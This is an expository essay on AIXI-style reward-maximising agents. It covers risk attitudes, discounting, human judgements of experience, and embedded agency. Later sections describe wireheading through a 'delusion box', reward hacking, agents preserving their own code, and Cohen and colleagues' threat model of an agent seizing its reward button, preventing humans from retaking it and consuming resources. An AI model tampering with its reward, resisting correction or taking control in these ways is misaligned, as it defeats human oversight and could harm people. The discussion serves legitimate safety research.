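AIXI is risk-neutral about its total reward, but its rewards can make it cautious about other things. Suppose an agent collects points in a game, and each reward is the change in the square root of its score. The first point is worth 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32. A guaranteed 5 points is worth 2.24 and an even chance of 10 points or none is worth 1.58, so the agent takes the guaranteed 5.

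Some attitudes to risk don't correspond to any utility function of histories. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that maximises its average total reward minus a penalty for variance. The agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses whether to add 1. If it always adds 1, its total is 1 or 2, so the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. If it adds 1 only after a 0, its total is always 1. With a penalty of 3 times the variance, the first policy scores 0.75 and the second scores 1. The agent's best choice depends on what happened before, which Bowling and colleagues trace to a failure of the fifth axiom. They note that a richer record of the past can solve this.

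A richer record can make this policy optimal, but even rewards that depend on the whole history can't reproduce the agent's full ranking of gambles. The agent prefers 2 for certain to 1 for certain, but it also prefers 1 for certain to an even chance of 1 or 2, which violates the independence axiom.

Limits on averages cause the same problem. Suppose a robot may use at most 10 litres of fuel on average. Plan A uses 10 litres and earns 1, plan B uses 15 and earns 3, and plan C uses 5 and earns nothing. The robot prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose it must choose between an even mixture of A and C and an even mixture of B and C. Both are within the limit, so it prefers the mixture with B, which earns 1.5 instead of 0.5. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such goals can violate independence and continuity.

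### Separating risk from time

When an agent adds up discounted rewards, its discount function determines how it trades early rewards against late ones, but it always averages over chance. Haskell uses a more general form, which goes back to work by David Kreps and Evan Porteus in 1978:

$$V(h)=W\bigl(c,\;M(V(h'))\bigr)$$

*M* is the risk aggregator, which turns the uncertain value of the next history *h′* into a single number. *W* is the time aggregator, which combines this number with present consumption *c*. For an agent with geometric discounting, *M* is the average and *W* adds γ times that average to the present reward. Replacing the average with an aggregator that gives a lower number when the value is uncertain makes the agent risk-averse without changing its choices between certain outcomes. In Haskell's theory, both aggregators can also depend on the past.

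An agent like this can care about when it learns something, even if it can't act on the information. Suppose it will get 4 or nothing in two steps, with equal chances, and γ is 0.5. A risk-neutral agent values this at 0.5 whenever it learns the result. A cautious alternative is the entropic risk measure, which replaces the average of a gamble *G* with

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\mathbb{E}\,[\,e^{-\beta G}\,]$$

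A larger β makes the agent more cautious. If β is 1 and the agent applies this measure at each step, the prospect is worth about 0.28 when the agent learns the result after one step and 0.17 when it learns the result after two.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* applies the risk measure once, to the total discounted reward. In its example, an agent on a grid can go for one of six numbered prizes, and the higher-numbered ones take longer to reach. Prize 4 is always worth 20, while each of the others is worth one of two equally likely amounts. The agent chooses a different prize under each of the six combinations of three attitudes to risk and two discount functions.

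| Attitude to risk | Geometric, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Prize 2: 70 or 0 | Prize 1: 40 or 0 |
| Averse, β = 0.5 | Prize 3: 40 or 10 | Prize 5: 70 or 20 |
| More averse, β = 1.5 | Prize 4: 20 for certain | Prize 6: 40 or 30 |

Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose an earlier prize and both risk-averse agents choose a later one. Hyperbolic weights fall steeply at first and then more gently, so the risk-neutral agent takes the nearest gamble. The risk-averse agents put little value on the early gambles, so they lose less by waiting for a safer prize.

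AIXI could have any of these preferences with suitable rewards. For a given β, the entropic measure ranks gambles in the same order as the expected value of −*e*^(−β*G*), which is an ordinary utility function of the history. The rewards would only have to match the changes in this utility as the total grows. *Decoupling Time and Risk* similarly gives the agent a running record of its past rewards.

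This kind of caution fades over time. The agent judges every gamble by its effect on the total as weighted from the first step. When the weights have a finite sum, later gambles can change that total less and less. Over a small enough range, a smooth utility function is almost a straight line, so the agent's ranking of actions approaches the risk-neutral one. The paper shows that, for rewards between 0 and 1, switching to a risk-neutral policy at step *T* causes a loss of at most β/8 times the square of the total weight remaining at *T*. With β = 1.5 and γ = 0.9, the largest possible total is 10, and the bound is about 0.28 for a switch at step 20 and 0.0005 for one at step 50.

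## How people weigh brief and long experiences

Economists usually model a person as an agent that adds up discounted rewards, much as AIXI does. Researchers test this model by offering people money at different times and by asking them to judge experiences they have just had. In both kinds of test, many people's responses don't fit a fixed weighted sum of rewards.

### Money now or more money later

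Many people would take $20 now over $50 in three weeks, but would choose $50 in three years and three weeks over $20 in three years. Lattimore and Hutter use this example because geometric discounting can't explain it. If a time step is a week and each dollar counts as one unit of reward, the extra three-week wait multiplies the value of the $50 by γ³ in both cases. A person who takes the $20 now must have a γ³ below 0.4, and so should also prefer the $20 in three years. That person would also want nearly $8 million a year from now in exchange for $1 today.

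Hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward *n* steps away by 1/(1 + κ*n*), fits both choices. With κ = 1 per week, $50 in three weeks is worth $12.50 now, so the person takes the $20. When the $20 is three years away, it is worth about 13 cents and the $50 about 31 cents, so the person plans to wait. The preference switches when the $20 is one week away. Ainslie (2009) reports in *Pleasure and Aversion* that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that this curve fits the choices of people and other animals better than a geometric one.

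But the two answers don't prove that anyone is inconsistent over time. The person gives both on the same day, and an agent with a fixed but uneven list of weights could give the same answers and still keep to its plan. To observe a change of mind, a researcher would have to ask again three years later.

*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002), by Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue, reviews the evidence. It describes a 1981 study in which Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later instead of $15 now. The table gives the median answers, the yearly discount rate each implies (with continuous compounding), and the value of κ that would produce that rate.

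| Delay | Median answer | Yearly rate | κ per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $20 | 345% | 4.0 |
| One year | $50 | 120% | 2.3 |
| Ten years | $100 | 19% | 0.57 |

Hyperbolic discounting describes people better than geometric discounting, but neither is right. Under each model, the discounting parameter would be the same in every row, but the geometric rate falls 18-fold and the hyperbolic κ falls sevenfold.

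Frederick and colleagues also found that estimates of people's discount rates ranged from below zero to infinity, and that newer estimates were no more consistent than older ones. When they left out studies with delays of a year or less, the estimated rates no longer fell as delays increased. They suspected that many studies mix a pure preference for earlier rewards with other factors, such as inflation and doubts about whether the later payment will arrive. A summing agent would also take those other factors into account.

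Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, offered such choices to 13,629 people in 61 countries, scaling the amounts to local incomes. Americans first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. Those who took the $500 were then offered $600 for waiting, and $750 if they still refused. The researchers scored each person's answers from 0 (most patient) to 19 (least patient). The average was 10.3, and national averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Scores varied much more within countries than between them.

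The researchers also looked for five patterns that the standard model doesn't predict, and 54% of participants showed at least one. No single pattern appeared in more than about 40% of participants. Someone who always takes the earlier money shows none of the patterns, so a person without any of them isn't necessarily a geometric discounter. All the choices were hypothetical, though Ruggeri and colleagues cite evidence that people choose much the same way when the money is real.

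The most common pattern was to discount gains more than losses. Someone who does this would rather receive $500 now than $550 in a year, but would also rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year. A weighted sum can produce this pattern if reward isn't proportional to money, so that each extra dollar gained matters a little less and each extra dollar lost a little more. Present bias is harder to explain this way. A person with present bias prefers $500 now to $550 in a year, but prefers $550 in two years to $500 in one. Whatever the two amounts are worth to them, the first year of delay must reduce value by a larger factor than the second.

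### Judging an experience afterwards

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which 32 male students put their hands in cold water. In the short trial, a student held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to about 15 °C, which most students still found unpleasant. The students expected a third trial and had to choose which of the first two to repeat.

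Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long trial. They had rated their discomfort throughout both trials on a scale from 0 to 14. Discomfort was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and fell by an average of 2.65 during the long trial's extra 30 seconds. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell, 17 chose the long trial, as did 5 of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment without the continuous ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

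These choices break the rule that adding pain to the end of an episode can only make it worse, which Kahneman and colleagues call temporal monotonicity. If discomfort is a negative reward and a dry hand gives 0, an agent that sums rewards chooses the short trial, whatever positive weights it gives them. The researchers consider the students' choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to stay in the slowly warming water.

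They explain this with the peak-end rule, under which people judge an episode by roughly the average of how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end. Its length then has little effect, which psychologists call duration neglect. In an earlier study, Carol Varey and Kahneman showed people lists of discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes. People judged the second episode in this table much less unpleasant than the first.

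| Discomfort ratings | Sum | Average | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5.0 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |

The average of all the moments ranks the episodes in the same order, but only the peak-end rule predicts a large difference.

Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in hospital patients. They asked 154 people having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, to rate their pain every minute. Pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes predicted how painful patients later judged the procedure to have been. The procedure's length, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, had no significant effect on that judgment.

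Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the idea in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For about half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which hurt less than the rest of the procedure. These patients rated their final pain at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 in the other group, and the whole procedure at 4.4, compared with 4.9. A larger share of them came back for another colonoscopy over the following years (53% against 48%), but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history and findings.

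The trial is stronger evidence for duration neglect than for the peak-end rule. Patients' ratings of the whole procedure correlated with their average pain (0.56), worst pain (0.44) and final pain (0.33), but only weakly with the procedure's length (0.10). Longer procedures were no milder per minute, so they generally involved more pain in total, but patients' memories hardly reflected this.

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes by Alaybek and colleagues (2022), had similar results. The peak and end together correlated with people's later judgements at 0.58, about as strongly as the overall average did. The effect of duration was close to zero.

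The peak and end usually rise and fall with the average, so their separate influence is hard to measure. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it in everyday life in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* Several times a day for four weeks, their 1,889 participants reported how happy they felt, and then they looked back. The average of the reports was the strongest predictor in every analysis. When people said how happy they were in general, the average had a standardised weight of 0.52, and the best and last moments had weights of about 0.13 each. When the researchers asked people to estimate their average report, the best and last moments had no detectable influence.

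On this evidence, people's overall judgements are closer to an average than to a sum, with some extra weight on the best or worst moment and on the final one. An agent that judged experiences by their average would prefer one day at a reward of 1 to a year at 0.9. But a question about how painful something was is partly about intensity, and a patient can reasonably answer it without considering how long the pain lasted. Kahneman and colleagues also expect duration to matter when an experience is much longer or shorter than people anticipated.

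### Axioms for adding up experience

The students' choices can be mistakes only if there is a better way to judge an episode. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) argue for adding up its moments, using the example of a series of painful injections. If nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of two injections, then the total pain of a series is the sum of the pain of each injection.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, turn this into a formal theory. They distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad it feels. Each moment has a level of experienced utility, with 0 for a neutral feeling, and an episode is a record of these levels over time. They propose three axioms for judging whole episodes:

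- Adding a neutral stretch to an episode doesn't change its overall utility.
- Making a moment feel better never lowers the overall utility.
- If an episode consists of two parts, replacing one part with a better one improves the whole.

Together with their assumptions about measurement, the axioms hold if and only if the overall utility ranks episodes in the same order as

$$\int v(u(t))\,dt,\qquad v(0)=0$$

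where *u*(*t*) is the feeling at time *t* and *v* is a function that never decreases.

By the first axiom, the short cold-water trial is as good as the same trial followed by 30 neutral seconds. Thirty seconds of pain are worse than 30 neutral seconds, so by the third axiom, replacing the neutral seconds with painful ones makes the episode worse. The long trial is therefore worse than the short one.

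The function *v* determines how intensity trades off against duration. If one minute of pain at level 7 is as bad as two minutes at level 6, then *v*(7) is twice *v*(6). So the theory doesn't require adding up raw ratings, and it doesn't specify how long a mild pain must last to be as bad as a sharp one. In AIXI's equation, the reward already plays the role of *v*.

The axioms also rule out discounting. With γ = 0.9, adding a neutral step before a pleasant episode reduces the episode's value by 10%, but under the first axiom the step should make no difference. An AIXI that has a fixed lifetime and weights all rewards equally satisfies this axiom as long as the episode still fits within the agent's lifetime.

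In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, Mitrouchev (2023) finds philosophical problems with two of the theory's assumptions. Time neutrality gives every moment the same weight whenever it occurs. Separability means that a moment contributes the same amount whatever comes before or after it. The best-known objections to judging a life by adding up its moments challenge either separability or the assumption that intensity can be traded for duration.

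### The shape of a life

David Velleman's essay "Well-Being and Time" (1991) compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and years of setbacks but ends in success and a peaceful old age. The other begins happily, with early triumphs, but declines into misery. Velleman supposes that both lives contain the same total of momentary well-being, but thinks most people would consider the first better.

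People's preference for improvement would explain this judgement. Frederick and colleagues report that most people in one study preferred a job with rising wages to an otherwise identical one with level or falling wages, even though falling wages bring the money sooner. Velleman explains the judgement differently. Later events can change what earlier ones mean in a person's life, and he thinks this affects how good the life is.

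Velleman gives the example of a person who has ten bad years of marriage followed by lasting contentment. In one version, the person divorces and is happy with someone else. In the other, the couple work through their troubles and the marriage becomes happy. The person feels equally good at each age in both versions, but the ten years were wasted in the first and contributed to the later happiness in the second. Velleman thinks the second life is better, and concludes that the value of a life can't depend only on how good each moment is.

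A defender of adding can reply that the lives in the first comparison aren't really equal. Someone who succeeds late has pleasant memories of the struggle, and someone in decline feels regret. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin require the momentary levels to include such after-effects. Readers may find it hard to imagine the two lives without these after-effects, and so count them twice.

People may judge whole lives as unreliably as they judge cold water. Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi reported in 2001 that people rated a wonderful life that ended suddenly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. They called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. People also rated a terrible life as better if it had extra years that were less bad. If the peak-end rule distorts judgements of lives in this way, people's preference for a life that ends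 well is weak evidence that such a life is better.

That reply doesn't work against the marriage example, because both versions have the same best moments, worst moments and ending. The defender can instead argue that the second version is no better for the person, since nothing feels different. Or the defender can accept Velleman's judgement and make the reward depend on the history, as it did for the diner, by giving extra reward when the marriage recovers. Someone who thinks that only feelings matter has no reason to make that change, so the example mainly tests whether anything besides feelings matters.

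### Haydn and the oyster

In *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), Roger Crisp imagines an angel who offers an unborn soul a choice of two lives. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular and die at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, which will feel only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

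Suppose each year as Haydn is worth 0.9 and each year as the oyster 0.001. Haydn's 77 years are worth 69.3 in total, and the oyster's life is worth more once it lasts longer than 69,300 years. Many people would refuse the oyster's life however long it was, which conflicts with the idea that enough of a small good can always outweigh a great one. Unlike Velleman's example, this one doesn't depend on the order of events.

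One reply is to accept the result, as the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart did in the 1920s when he discussed a similar oyster-like life. Nobody has a clear idea of what 69,300 years would be like, and people may picture boredom, which the oyster doesn't feel.

Another reply is that the function *v* may be flat near zero. If the oyster's faint pleasure has a value of 0, any amount of it still adds up to 0. But a long enough life of a pleasure just strong enough to have a positive value would still have a higher total than Haydn's.

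Discounting avoids the problem. With γ = 0.99 per year, Haydn's 77 years are worth 0.485 on a scale where a reward of 1 every year forever is worth 1, and the oyster's life is worth 0.001 even if it never ends. The agent chooses Haydn's life, but for the wrong reason, because discounting gives little weight to rewards in the distant future. If Haydn's life began 616 years from now, the agent would choose an endless oyster life that starts now.

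John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are so much better than others that people who know both wouldn't give them up for any quantity of the lesser kind. An ordinary sum can't express such a ranking unless it limits how much the lesser pleasure can contribute in total. If we start with Haydn's life and repeatedly make each year 1% less good while doubling the number of years, each change nearly doubles the total and seems an improvement when considered alone. After 677 changes, the years are no better than the oyster's. Anyone who still prefers Haydn's life must either say that at least one change made things worse or give up the principle that "better than" is transitive. Defenders of adding find both options harder to believe than the conclusion that a long enough oyster life is better than Haydn's.

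### How far ahead people plan

Hutter's impression is that people rarely plan further ahead than they have already lived. This would fit power discounting with an exponent of 2, if the horizon is defined as the span of time that carries half of the remaining weight. Lattimore and Hutter add that children plan only a few months or at most years ahead, while adults also think about retirement, and they cite one study that estimated discount rates. This evidence makes it plausible that horizons lengthen between childhood and middle age, but it does not support the stronger claim that they grow in proportion to age.

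The same weights fit choices about money badly. With an exponent of 2 and money as the reward, a 20-year-old who gave up $15 now would want about $15.13 in a month, $16.54 in a year or $33.75 in ten years. The median answers in Thaler's study were $20, $50 and $100. Matching them would require an exponent of about 69 for the one-month delay, 25 for one year and 4.7 for ten years. People may plan their careers and spending by different standards, or their answers about money may reflect doubts and immediate needs as much as any discount function.

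The fit is also poor in old age. A 40-year-old in a rich country can expect to live roughly another 40 years, but at 80 an exponent of 2 puts half of the remaining weight after age 160. Multiplying each weight by the chance of still being alive would correct this, making the horizon shrink in later life instead of growing.

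## When the agent is part of the world it acts on

People's choices affect how long they live, how clearly they think and what they will want later. But AIXI's actions affect only the observations and rewards it receives. The agent stays outside its world, like someone playing a video game. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents dualistic and contrasts them with embedded agents, which are smaller than their surroundings, made of the same material, and able to change themselves.

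### What AIXI takes for granted

AIXI's equation maximizes over the agent's action at every future step, so it assumes that the agent will still be there and will still choose well. In the two-step example with environments E and F, going Right first is worth about 1.17 because the equation assumes that AIXI will choose the best second action after seeing the first reward. Suppose going Right also exposes the agent's computer to damage. The agent then makes the best second choice only with probability *s*, and otherwise gets nothing at that step. Going Right is now worth 0.2 + 0.97 × *s*, which beats the sure 0.9 from going Left only if *s* is above about 0.72. To calculate this value, the agent would have to replace the maximum over its second action with a prediction of what it will do.

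AIXI can sometimes reach the correct expected sum of rewards indirectly. Its prior includes worlds in which actions often stop working after the agent goes Right, and the rewards in these worlds are the same as they would be if the agent's computer were damaged. But AIXI can treat the damage only as a rule of the outside world. Every hypothesis is a program and AIXI is incomputable, so no hypothesis describes a computer that produces AIXI's choices.

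The equation also assumes that computing an action has no effect on the world. It counts time in steps, and the next step doesn't begin until the agent acts, however long the calculation takes. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game in which this assumption fails. An agent can take one prize from a box, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten, for a reward of 10. Cracking it takes a great deal of computation, which heats the agent, and the box contains a thermometer that destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The reward therefore depends on how the agent computes its action as well as on the action itself, which is not true of any environment in AIXI's class. The computable version, AIXItl, runs a vast number of programs at every step, so it would overheat even if it chose to take only one prize.

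Reducing the computation a predictor needs doesn't solve the problem of size. A predictor that runs 1,000 programs for up to 1,000 steps each per turn needs about a million steps per turn, and a world that contains it must compute at least that many. None of the 1,000 programs can be that world, because each stops after at most 1,000 steps. Soares points out that such a predictor assigns zero probability to its own existence.

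### The anvil argument

Suppose AIXI controls a robot that carries AIXI's own computer. Critics have argued that it might drop an anvil on the computer to see what happens. AIXI's prior includes programs that stop producing output after the anvil falls, and others that give a reward of 0 from then on. But AIXI has no hypothesis in which the anvil ends its choices by crushing the computer that makes them. It calculates as if it will go on choosing the best action at every later step.

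The error can make an agent underestimate what it would lose in a deadly experiment. In the lever example with γ = 0.99, the agent needed only about a 1% chance of success if it could go back, but more than 50% if it couldn't. An agent that overlooks damage to itself may use the 1% threshold even when it can't go back.

Hutter has replied that people long believed in an immaterial soul and mostly got along fine. Cole Wyeth, who discussed this with him, objected that people can learn that their minds are physical, for example by seeing that an electrode in the brain changes what someone does. The two eventually found they had been assuming different rules for what AIXI does after an action it did not choose.

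Suppose an engineer's electrode makes the robot turn left when AIXI has chosen right. Under one rule, AIXI accepts "left" as its own past action and plans from there. Its history shows a left turn followed by the usual results, so it learns nothing about the electrode. Under the other rule, AIXI ignores the recorded actions and recalculates what it would have chosen at each past step. Its history then shows that it chose right but saw the robot turn left whenever the electrode was on. AIXI can learn this pattern and infer that crushing the computer would permanently interfere with its choices.

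Wyeth proved that the recalculating version performs as well under any computable interference as an ordinary AIXI would if the interference were part of its environment. This makes the anvil much less of a threat, as long as engineers first let the agent experience some harmless tampering. However, the proof applies only to the ideal agent. An approximation that received more computing power might mistake its earlier, poorer choices for interference, and Wyeth could not establish what it would do in that case.

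Other critics answered that people don't avoid injury by reasoning alone. They also feel pain, and people who can't feel it often injure themselves badly. Designers could imitate pain by lowering the reward when sensors detect damage, without having to explain to AIXI what its body is.

One commenter argued that the anvil problem has nothing to do with the separation of agent and world, because any agent that learns by trial and error can make a mistake it can't undo. That is true of an agent with no relevant experience, but people can foresee their own deaths by generalising from what happens to others. After watching other robots break, AIXI can likewise predict that its camera will go dark, but it can't represent the anvil as stopping its own calculation.

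### A game that requires self-modification

Soares also devised a game that an agent can win only by rewriting itself. It takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid of robots whose programs are stored in memory registers that other robots can inspect. One robot, Rob, carries cargo worth $1, and another, Omega, carries cargo worth $100 in the next cell. The game lasts five steps, and Rob's score is the value of the cargo in its home cell at the end.

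Omega will drop its cargo on the third step if Rob commits to dropping its own. Omega checks this by reading Rob's first eight registers, which must contain a short program that will clearly drop the cargo and do nothing else on that step. Rob can then pick up the $100 and carry it home.

A small fixed program can do all this, but AIXItl can't, however often it plays. If AIXItl runs on Rob's registers, it controls only the register that holds its next action. Its own code occupies the others, and its actions can't change that code. AIXItl could win if it stood outside Botworld and wrote a program for Rob, so its failure comes from being inside the world rather than from poor planning.

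A designer could let AIXItl's output overwrite its program registers, but the resulting agent would no longer be AIXItl, and the theorems about AIXItl would not apply to it. The agent might replace itself with a program that didn't predict or plan at all.

Few real situations involve an opponent that reads an agent's code and demands an exact format. Computations more often affect the world through heat, delay and energy use, and the Heating Up game requires only a thermometer to measure that heat.

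### Four agents and a delusion box

An embedded agent may also be able to interfere with the equipment that delivers its rewards, which is called wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how people specified the reward. A cleaning robot rewarded for leaving no visible dirt can hack its reward by hiding dirt under a carpet. Its dirt sensor still works, but visible dirt is the wrong thing to measure. The robot would be wireheading if it changed the number the sensor reports.

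Ring and Orseau study this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) using an imaginary device called a delusion box. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which changes nothing at first, but the agent can reprogram it at each step. They compare four agents that resemble AIXI except in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
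| Reinforcement-learning | Rewards | Sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, judged by its observations | Produces observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its environment | Does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent needs some confidence that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability of this, and let *r* be the average reward the agent would get without using the box. Using it is worth at least *P*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent could get a perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

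$$P>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

This gives 67% when *r* is 0.5 and 91% when *r* is 0.9. The agent would usually start earlier, since it can rarely expect a perfect reward in a world without a box.

The goal-seeking agent values success half as much for each step of delay. If it can fake success with three observations but needs ten actions to achieve it, a 1/128 chance that the fake works is enough to match certain success in the real world. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it would make more errors in the real world. The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box, because it learns little about the rest of the world from a sequence it programmed itself.

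Ring and Orseau compare using the box to taking drugs, but note that the reinforcement-learning agent keeps its ability to reason. It can change its reward and leave its other observations as they are. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer observe the world.

### Why lasting control is worth so much

AIXI values control of its reward signal so highly because it sums rewards over its whole future. With γ = 0.99, a high that gives a reward of 1 for ten steps and then 0 forever is worth only 0.10, so an agent with a steady reward of 0.5 would refuse it. But the same agent would go without reward for up to 68 steps to get a reward of 1 at every step after that. With γ = 0.999, it would go without for up to 692 steps.

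If failure would leave the agent with nothing and trying sacrifices little reward, the agent makes the attempt only when its chance of success is higher than its present steady reward. An agent that gets 0.9, for example, needs a chance above 90%. High rewards therefore discourage risky attempts, but the agent still has a motive to make an attempt that is safe.

Once the agent receives the maximum reward, it can gain only by keeping it. What happens next still matters to the agent because most of the value lies in later steps. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance at each step of losing the reward forever, the agent's future is worth about 0.50 of the maximum. Reducing that chance to 0.1% raises the value to 0.91, and reducing it to 0.01% raises the value to 0.99.

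Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion when they also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement for the agent's program is one that sets the box's output to 0. If the agent has programmed the box to give a reward of 1 at every step, it can lose reward only by losing its program. It then has the same best policy as an agent whose only goal is to keep its original code.

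The prediction-seeking agent also tries to survive, but watching for danger means taking in observations that it may fail to predict. The goal-seeking agent may find a safe place and then use the box, or it may pursue the real goal if that is less dangerous. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to preserve its code, but survival alone isn't enough to achieve its goal. Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general AI. They support most of these results with arguments, not full proofs. The design also doesn't let people give the agent any other task.

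Limiting what an agent can gain by tampering with its reward signal may not prevent tampering in practice. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) demonstrates this with a standard learning agent whose reward models a need it can satisfy. The return from tampering is provably limited, but the agent can still get stuck on this poor strategy. This is a failure of learning, whereas AIXI would take control of the signal because doing so maximises its expected sum of future rewards.

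### Rewards as messages about the world

Soares objects to defining an agent's goal by what the agent observes. If an agent gets reward when its camera shows smiling faces, it can put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera. People can punish this while they control the reward, but an agent that expects to gain control later has a reason to cooperate only until it does.

The alternative is to let utility depend on the world itself. Soares's example is an agent that should create as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and nothing in a program has to be labelled "carbon". Designers would need a way to find the carbon atoms in whatever model the agent learns, even if that model uses physics they have never seen. Soares calls this the problem of ontology identification and considers it unsolved.

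*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that observations can't settle which goal a reward refers to. Suppose people press a button to reward an agent whenever a room is tidy. The agent can conclude that tidy rooms produce reward, or that button presses do. Both explanations fit everything it has seen. If the agent presses the button in an untidy room and gets a reward, it confirms that the button matters. If people catch it and send a reward of 0 instead, that still fits the idea that its reward is whatever they send. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute this idea.

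In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen lists the six assumptions behind the argument:

- The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of possible explanations of its environment.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
- It has no strong initial bias against the explanation that its goal is the physical signal.
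- It can test this explanation at a small cost.
- If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win.

The second, third and fourth assumptions turn the problem into the choice between two levers. Tidying the room gives a steady reward of, say, 0.9. Taking over the button may give 1 forever, and finding out takes one step without reward. A far-sighted agent runs the test even if it thinks the button explanation is unlikely. With γ = 0.99, a chance of about 8% is enough. A short-sighted agent has to be fairly sure of the explanation first, which is why Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sighted agents as a possible remedy.

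The last two assumptions are that, after the test, people would want to take the button back, which would give the agent a reason to prevent them, and that the agent could always use more energy to make its control a little safer. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

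Cohen describes several ways the assumptions could fail. An agent that has only played chess may find it much simpler to suppose that wins produce reward than to imagine a computer with a memory cell that records them. An agent that maximises reward only within one session, while locked in a room with its operator, may have no way to interfere before the session ends. An agent that imitates people or plans pessimistically may decline to run the test. Cohen expects few developers to rely on such designs unless they accept the argument or the law requires them to. Even on deliberately optimistic assumptions, he gives only a 10% chance that the argument fails for every dangerously advanced agent built without such precautions.

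A different objection is that an agent trained with rewards won't necessarily try to get them. Training may give it other goals that happened to earn reward, just as people pursue many things besides stimulation of the brain's reward system. Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without aiming at reward. For example, an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to use the score to work out what counts as success. He attributes people's other goals partly to instincts they are born with rather than learn through reward.

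One reader answered with the example of a monk who predicts that a drug would feel better than any meditation but refuses it because it would change what he wants. An agent could likewise understand how its reward works without wanting to control it. This objection has some force against Cohen's predictions about trained systems, because being able to pursue reward in a game doesn't show that an agent pursues it everywhere. The objection doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI's definition makes the expected sum of rewards its only goal.

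### Joint AIXI and the repeated bit

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to make it predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call this version joint AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Ordinary AIXI predicts responses using programs that take its actions as given, whereas joint AIXI uses Solomonoff's original prior for the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards. To evaluate an action, joint AIXI conditions this prior on the history so far and that action to predict the response.

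With this change, the agent treats its own action as evidence about which world it is in. Suppose joint AIXI considers two equally likely descriptions of its life. In one, it goes Left 90% of the time and gets a reward of 0.2 whatever it does. In the other, it goes Right 90% of the time and always gets 0.8. Ordinary AIXI would expect 0.5 from either action. For joint AIXI, going Right is strong evidence for the better life, so it expects 0.74 from going Right and 0.26 from going Left, and it goes Right even though the action has no effect on the reward.

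Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. The agent treats its action as evidence about the world and chooses the action that would be the best news. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. Wyeth and Hutter note that joint AIXI is evidential only about its present action, because it doesn't treat the later actions it intends to take as evidence in advance.

An agent that predicts itself too well can also have problems. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that can take either $5 or $10. If it is certain that it will take the $5, it assigns zero probability to taking the $10, so the expected value of taking the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined.

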